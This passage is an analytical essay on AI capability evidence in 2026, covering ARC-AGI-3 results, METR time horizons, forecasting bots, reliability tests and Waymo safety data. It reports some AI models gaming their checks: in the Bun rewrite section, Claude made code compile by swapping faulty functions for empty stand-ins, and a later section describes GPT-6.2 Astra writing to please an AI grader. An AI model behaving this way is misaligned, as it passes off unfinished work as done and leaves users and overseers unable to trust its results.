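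These scores probably overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar problems. The puzzle files store colours as numbers, such as 3 for green. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it didn't give the model the name of the test or the colour code, yet the model's reasoning used the correct colours. The foundation concluded that the training data must have included a lot of ARC material. It also believes that models have been trained on huge numbers of similar machine-generated puzzles, whether or not the companies intended this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this a new form of contamination, because a model trained on so many similar puzzles has little left to work out, even though it hasn't seen the answer.

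### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Twenty-five are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the foundation's competition. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games come without instructions, rules or stated goals. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier.

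In a game called cd82, for example, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and a picture in the top left corner is the target. The player has to discover all this, then work out that the container's orientation determines which side gets painted. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a simulation of sand or for Flood-It, an existing colouring game.

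A model can also win a level for the wrong reason. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves by acting on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on targets until its run failed.

When the foundation says, as it often does, that people score 100%, it means that every game can be solved by people, though many individuals fail at some of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The number of moves a model has to match on each level is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. The model is therefore compared with a typical successful player, which is a harder standard than a typical player.

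If that human number is h and the model takes a moves, its score for the level is

(h / a)².

A model that needs as many moves as the human baseline gets 100%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The foundation stops the run at about five times the baseline to save money. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus, and later levels count for more. Because the score squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's moves, a model that tries everything until something works scores poorly.

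Only moves in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience the model needed, but not how much computation it used. This follows Chollet's definition closely and suits reasoning models very well.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch, no leading model reached 1%. The table shows how scores rose during 2026. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own software, which treats every company's model alike. The last column gives each model's best score in other software, usually a harness that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The figures come from ARC Prize, except GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score, which OpenAI measured itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores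 for the last three models.

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

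According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than people did. The foundation says it had expected before the launch that even a model able to finish the games would need to explore much more than a person.

Recordings of the games suggest what had changed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had identified local effects without finding the general rule, but Astra wrote itself compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take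 on GPT-6 Astra*, felt vindicated by the symbolic notes, though the model didn't need a separately built symbolic component to write them.

These games are a fairly direct test of the claim that language models fail where memory doesn't help, and the best models now pass. The results also count against the foundation's own view from the spring that reasoning models depend on knowing a field well. GPT-5.5's attempts suggest that general knowledge of video games can hurt a model's play here as much as help it.

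Smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model scored 78.1% and 5.81%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Some of these models may have run only in the standard harness, which would make them look worse than they are, but Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. Doing well on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at ARC-AGI-3's games, perhaps because the puzzles have become too familiar.

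Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they finished, so Astra was roughly 19 times as expensive as a successful person. The foundation suggests that a fairer comparison would use the price of the energy a person's brain consumes, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. That comparison overstates the difference, because OpenAI's price also covers chips, staff and profit. Astra needs less experience than a person, but by either comparison it uses far more resources to learn from it.

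### A missing faculty or a handicap?

Astra's two scores come from the same weights. In the standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only what it wrote in its visible reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises older material when the history gets too long. Differences in the reasoning setting explain very little of the gap, since at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider adapter.

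The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. A better reason to care about the lower score comes from ARC Prize, which thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Knowing what will matter later is arguably part of intelligence, and a model that keeps poor notes partly lacks that ability. On this view, the adapter makes up for a real weakness in the model.

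But nobody tests people that way. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the adapter to a person's ordinary memory of what they have just tried. Someone who forgot every thought after each move of a game and had only a scribbled note to go on would also play badly. The standard harness also made Astra more expensive, at $26,098 for its best run, probably because the model had to keep working out the same things.

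By Chollet's own rule, software is unfair if its developers made it for the benchmark or built in knowledge of the benchmark, and fair if it is a general setting that every customer can use. The adapter is fair by this rule because any developer can call the features it relies on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival companies can't use OpenAI's adapter, but this matters little now that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has shown a similar jump with its own adapter.

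An earlier experiment illustrates what Chollet wants to exclude. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the harness contained a strategy that happened to suit only some games. Astra's adapter contains no strategy for any game, and the model solved nearly all of them with it.

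The table also shows, roughly, that a better model raised the score more than better software did. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra added about 55 points in the standard harness and about 62 with reasoning kept. The software change, keeping the reasoning, added about 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. These figures are approximate because OpenAI ran one of the four tests itself and the squared scoring distorts differences.

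Much of the adapter's benefit may come from a fuller record of which moves Astra had made and what they did, and not only from preserved reasoning. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. A winning paper in the foundation's 2026 competition also suggests that a fuller record helps. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

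On balance, the adapter mostly removed a handicap. It gave the model somewhere to keep information, but the model still had to work out the rules, guess the goal and plan its moves. Models are weak at taking notes, but this weakness is shrinking, since Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 81.2% in the standard harness. Neither harness changes the model's weights, so the games don't test continual learning. They also require remembering things only briefly, since people usually spent less than ten minutes on a game.

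### What small systems can do

The foundation's annual competition requires open-source systems that run offline, which rules out Astra and its rivals. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Commercial models had passed that threshold months earlier, but no competition entry had done so before. Yi-Chia Chen, working with an Austrian non-profit project called the Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, and Chen was 1.40 points behind, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

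Tufa Labs started with an approach close to Sutton's method and did better after moving to a language model. In summer 2025, it won a preview competition with a small network of a kind usually used for images. The network had no language training and used RL to learn which moves would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, mostly by searching efficiently until something worked. For the first prize of the 2026 competition, in June, the team switched to Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which wrote Python to solve each game. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that most of the improvement came from better base models and from letting the model see images. The two contests used different games, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

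Much smaller networks have done well on the grid puzzles without any pretraining on text. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the largest K2-Horizon model. It learned only from ARC data. Its builders gave every cell its row and column as coordinates, and created more training examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the existing ones. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one GPU. Another small transformer, described in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, achieved the result in the title.

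Both systems scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2, at about 17% and 7%. The best score there for a small model trained from scratch is 35.69%, by a network with 76 million parameters in the 2026 competition. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

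These small systems learn from far less data than large language models, which counts in their favor under Chollet's definition of intelligence. They reach a useful level after seeing about a thousand puzzles, while an LLM is first trained on trillions of tokens. But their builders knew exactly what kind of problem the networks would face and designed them for it. The foundation says that results from such targeted systems partly measure the intelligence of the people who made them. The small networks show that the puzzles don't require language or enormous scale, but none has yet come close to the leading language models on the games.

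### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. The same day, ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Its main reason is that the games are small and closed. In the games, unlike in most offices and laboratories, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite goal, and nothing happens until the player acts.

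The foundation's researchers said at the launch, when no model scored even 1%, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so their reservation predates the models' success. They do call the gap between AI and AGI a moving target and plan a new test whenever models beat the old one, so a sceptic might suspect that they will always find a reason not to call a system AGI. But after Astra's results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

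A more serious doubt is whether the games were still unfamiliar by September. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, as the foundation believes happened with the grid puzzles. The foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, which makes this harder, but OpenAI has published too little about Astra's training for outsiders to rule it out. If Astra had practised on similar games, its low number of moves would partly reflect that practice, and comparing it with people who had never seen such a game would be unfair.

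ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will measure what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require a new idea. Scores from the first few weeks will be more informative than later ones, because companies will have had little time to train for the test. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If the models that have now mastered ARC-AGI-3 show a similar drop on ARC-AGI-4, that would suggest they learn each new kind of test mainly through training. High early scores would be hard to explain unless the models can handle something unfamiliar.

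## Whether success spreads beyond work that can be checked

An ARC-AGI-3 game ends when the player wins, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Most paid work gives no such signal. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. That would not surprise Marcus, LeCun or Sutton, who have all treated code or mathematics as a special case.

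Defenders of language models expect the models' ability to spread to other kinds of work. Alexandr Wang thinks only know-how and practical details are missing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance that an AI will be able to automate AI research, or even do every digital task, in 2027. Both sides accept that today's models do best where a program can check the answer. They disagree about whether models will do as well at other work, so how fast models are improving at that work matters more than how good they are at it now.

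RL on code might teach habits that help elsewhere, such as breaking a job into parts and rechecking a doubtful step. Companies can also have a second model grade an essay or a plan, as a substitute for a checker. The risk is that the first model learns to get high grades without doing better work. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

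### Software with a million checks

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time worked through 535,496 lines in 11 days. One copy wrote each piece, and at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

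Few jobs come with better checks. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and the Rust compiler gave the agents a list of about 16,000 errors to fix. Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks, worked on both versions because they are written in a third language.

Even so, Claude at one point got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and it did this until Sumner changed the instructions. After the new version had passed every test, users still ran into 19 bugs that the old version didn't have. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the feature worked only in the developers' version. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

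Tests also miss much of what programmers care about. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark in which models repair real software, counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such software rejected half of the passing repairs because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Those repairs came from older models, but the problem is general, because a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain.

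### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If k were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with 12 hours of work, or that it works for 12 hours.

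In early 2026, models began to reach time horizons too long for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and estimated the rest. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* criticizes the intervals as too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an obviously better model released 15 months later.

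METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exact horizon is still uncertain, but the trend is hard to dispute. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the best model would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought that was much too low.

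This trend mostly describes work with a clear goal, because the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and well specified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the underlying index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

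### Proteins that someone has to make

Checking a protein design takes time and money because a laboratory has to make the protein and test whether it binds, or sticks, to its intended target. Many drugs work by binding to a target in this way. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design proteins that bind to intended targets by reasoning and writing code. The designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11% bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

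An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many candidates. If each design had an independent 11% chance, the probability that at least one of 20 would bind is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%.

In practice some targets are harder than others, so the chances aren't independent. The same 11% success rate would be useless to a doctor choosing a treatment, who can't try 20 on one patient and keep the best. How useful the rate is depends on whether a later check can catch the failures.

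The result does show a language model doing useful work far from pure mathematics. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes how the company still used a specialised model trained on protein data in 2025. It also warns that tests done only on a computer are often of limited value, which makes the new laboratory results more convincing. But specialised models still supplied some of the protein sequences and helped choose the candidates, so the result isn't due to the language model alone. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug.

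### Forecasts that nobody can check in advance

Forecasting is a harder case for the critics. Someone predicting in January whether a government will fall by May can't run a program to check the answer, and has to weigh incomplete, conflicting evidence. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are language models inside harnesses.

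For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The figures up to 2025 are from Metaculus, and the latest is from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Period | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
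|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Statistical tie |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about a quarter of one percent. The bots showed no clear improvement for a year, then caught up within the next year. The gap was already about this small in spring 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions.

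Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in one Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and an AI came third. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, but it can't easily explain all of these results.

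The critics could answer that forecasts can be checked too, once the events have happened. Companies can train a model on thousands of past questions whose outcomes are known, provided the model hasn't already read them. The model is also given precisely worded questions, whereas an adviser often has to work out which question matters. Still, forecasting elections and wars is very unlike the symbol manipulation that LeCun says language models are good at. If late and noisy feedback is enough for training, the critics' exception for checkable work covers much more than code and mathematics.

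### Paid work and who grades it

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. The figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) are estimates from ordinary work.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate roughly doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and more than doubled on the longer ones. The kind of task mattered more than its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that serves a model to users.

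TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If success depended only on whether work can be checked, infrastructure should have the highest rate, because it is the easiest of the three to test. The communication tasks may have been easier, or people may notice when code breaks but let a mediocre report pass, in which case weaker checking would make the agents look better.

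In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that METR's chart badly exaggerates what agents can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's chart are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

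Part of the difference arises because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Vague instructions and unstated standards could plausibly explain the factor of three or four that would remain. So agents are getting better at ordinary research work, but they are much less reliable there than on METR's tasks.

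Office work is harder to grade. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses whole freelance projects, and its graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In autumn 2025 the best model matched or beat the expert in about 48% of GDPval's comparisons, while the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Those scores are far too old to describe today's models, but they show how much measured success at office work depends on the size of the job and the standard of acceptance. According to Mowshowitz, the score OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra is from an internal second version of GDPval, so outsiders can't repeat that test.

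*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, combines both kinds of standard. The final numbers must be right, and the spreadsheet must follow professional conventions, with a limited number of lapses allowed. The best agents pass some of the tasks. The test has no human pass rate for comparison because its standard is based on what the work requires. That is reasonable for a buyer, but it leaves open how often a human analyst would also fail.

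### Judgment

METR's November update also includes tasks for which experts have no agreed procedure. In one, models had to design new ways of testing AI systems. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

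These results are the strongest evidence for the critics, because the same models do so well elsewhere. But one round of testing can't show a trend, and a model can score zero whether it is close to a useful design or nowhere near one. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from almost no points to most of those available in six months. A second round on the same kind of task will be much more informative than the first, especially if the judges don't know which designs came from a model.

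Mowshowitz gives a less formal example of the same weakness. He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, and says it can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wants. He had thought models no longer had this problem. If earlier models did better, the cause is more likely to be Astra's training than a limit on what language models can do.

### A high ceiling and a low floor

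Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. It has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Of the 18 models tested, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The gap between a model's best performance and its reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

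Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate over a series of answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but 16 in a row only 61% of the time. With the same error rate, a model can be superb at proving theorems and unsuitable for paying a company's invoices. Someone who wants a proof can tolerate failed attempts because one success is enough, whereas every wrong payment counts and may go unnoticed for weeks.

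The exam makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often a model can handle simple questions in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This would be expected if the model loses details when it first processes an image, because later reasoning can't recover them. LeCun could fairly take this as support for his view that systems built around language handle visual information poorly. The solution might be a different architecture for processing images, or just better training on them.

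The other finding suggests that training can improve reliability. Smaller and faster models had much larger gaps than the leading ones, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months. Nothing suggests that the companies replaced the basic design in that time. If token prediction kept reliability low, reliability should not have improved so quickly. Kelly and colleagues blame low reliability on how companies measure success, since most benchmarks reward a model for solving a hard problem once. A company that rewarded consistency in training would probably get more of it, though the last fraction of a percent may be much harder to gain.

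### What sales can show

More than a billion people use AI, and investors bought eagerly when Anthropic sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. Heavy users value the products highly. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These researchers work for the seller and don't pay for the agents, so a customer's answer would be more convincing, but it is hard to believe that the agents are of no use to them.

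Marcus objects that the industry has not yet earned back what it has spent. This matters to investors, but it is weak evidence about whether the products are useful. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion after running costs, while the company spends $5 billion on the next one. The company loses money even though the first model earned more than it cost. Whether the new spending is wise depends on what the next model will earn, which can't be determined from present sales or losses.

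Sales are even weaker evidence about AGI, since LeCun and Marcus both expected language models to be useful. Financial failure would also be weak evidence, because a method could lead to AGI and still cost more than customers will pay.

Sales are a particularly poor measure of quality when work is hard to check, because the buyer often can't check it. Someone who pays for business advice may be happy with a fluent report and not learn for years, if ever, that it was wrong. It would be stronger evidence if companies stopped paying people to review such work and did no worse than competitors that kept their reviewers.

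## Whether these systems can handle the physical world

Elon Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, in reply to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Hours later LeCun answered that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving" (cars that drive themselves in all conditions), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. According to NDTV, LeCun added that Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do with no prior training.

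LeCun had already used the driving argument against Musk in April 2024, when Hindustan Times reported him as saying that AI systems smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day. The argument is that machines can't yet drive as people do, that they can't yet drive everywhere, as level 5 requires, and that they need far more practice than people. One reply NDTV quotes is that superhuman driverless cars already carry paying customers. That is a good answer to the first claim, but it doesn't answer the other two.

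### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas.

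| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

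These are the company's own figures, but the American car insurers' research institute (IIHS) found similar results. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) adds that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

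According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say Waymo's accident figures may therefore mostly show that automatic emergency braking works.

The objection is fair about the size of the gap, because an alert person in a new car would also do better than average. But automatic braking alone probably doesn't explain Waymo's largest reduction in collisions between vehicles, which came at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Automatic braking mainly keeps a car from hitting something ahead of it.

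The range of places where Waymo operates is much less impressive. Clubic puts its fleet at more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, and the human figures in the table leave out freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to an Arizona news report, *Data* (2026). Some limits are political, since officials in several large cities are reluctant to allow the taxis because of traffic disruption and lost jobs. Even so, a 17-year-old who learns to drive in Phoenix can also drive in a town that nobody has prepared in advance, and LeCun is right that no car on the market can do this everywhere.

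### How much of the driver is a language model?

Transformer classes Waymo's software as a non-LLM system, and points out that language models have been trained on an enormous amount of writing about driving and still can't drive. But Waymo's software is no longer completely separate from language models. In December 2025 Waymo described a driving model in which one part combines data from cameras, radar and lasers and reacts quickly, while another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The system also predicts what other road users will do, which is part of what LeCun means by a world model.

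The crash figures don't show how much each of these parts contributed. Waymo's success and its remaining limits are therefore equally weak evidence about whether language models can handle the physical world. But its success does refute the broader idea that neural networks trained on large amounts of data can't drive safely.

### Twenty hours against nine million

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 9 million hours of driving at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour. How this compares with a person's practice depends on what counts as practice.

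| What counts for the person | Amount | Waymo's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 20 hours | 20 hours | About 450,000 |
| The supervised hours Florida requires | 50 hours | About 180,000 |
| A lifetime of driving | 850,000 miles | About 320 |
| All waking hours up to age 17 | About 93,000 hours | About 100 |

The last row assumes 15 waking hours a day. Most of those hours have nothing to do with roads, but during them a child learns how objects move, how far away things are and what other people are likely to do. Counting them shrinks the ratio by a factor of more than 4,000. Counting Waymo's simulated driving, which Transformer puts at billions of miles, increases the ratio. Even two billion miles would raise the first figure to nearly 4 million.

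None of these ratios measures how much practice Waymo needed to become safe. The insurers' study covered driving up to 2024 and found about the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo reports now, so most of the 271 million miles came after the cars were already safe. Waymo was also running a taxi service over those miles, so they were only partly practice.

Twenty hours of practice also doesn't make a teenager as safe as an average driver. At 30 miles an hour, a learner covers 600 miles in that time. An average driver has an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, so even someone three times as dangerous would have a more than 99% chance of driving 600 miles without one. A learner can therefore look competent long before anyone could know how safe they are, whereas a driverless taxi company has to demonstrate safety over millions of miles.

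LeCun's claim about practice still holds after these corrections, because even a hundredfold difference is large. The teenager's 20 hours come after 17 years of learning. The closest equivalent for a machine is therefore the extra training that an already trained model needs to learn a new physical skill, and the best evidence on that comes from robots.

### Turning a language model into a robot controller

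A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends a language model to control a robot. Developers start with a network that already handles text and images and train it on recordings of robots at work, often steered remotely by a person. The network learns to produce the recorded movements from the camera images and the instruction.

For RT-2, a VLA built in 2023, Google divided each direction of movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If a hand could move 10 centimetres in one direction, a step would be about 0.4 millimetres. The network could then output a movement the same way it outputs a word, and training could lower the same −log p as pretraining. The hope is that knowledge from text and pictures carries over, so that a robot can find a watering can even if no recording included one.

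LeCun said in February 2026 that generative methods fail on continuous, noisy data, according to Hindustan Times. A vision-language-action model (VLA) avoids part of this problem because it takes in noisy images but doesn't have to generate them, and its possible movements are few enough to list. His other objection still applies to the basic design, which learns what a demonstrator would do next without having to predict the consequences.

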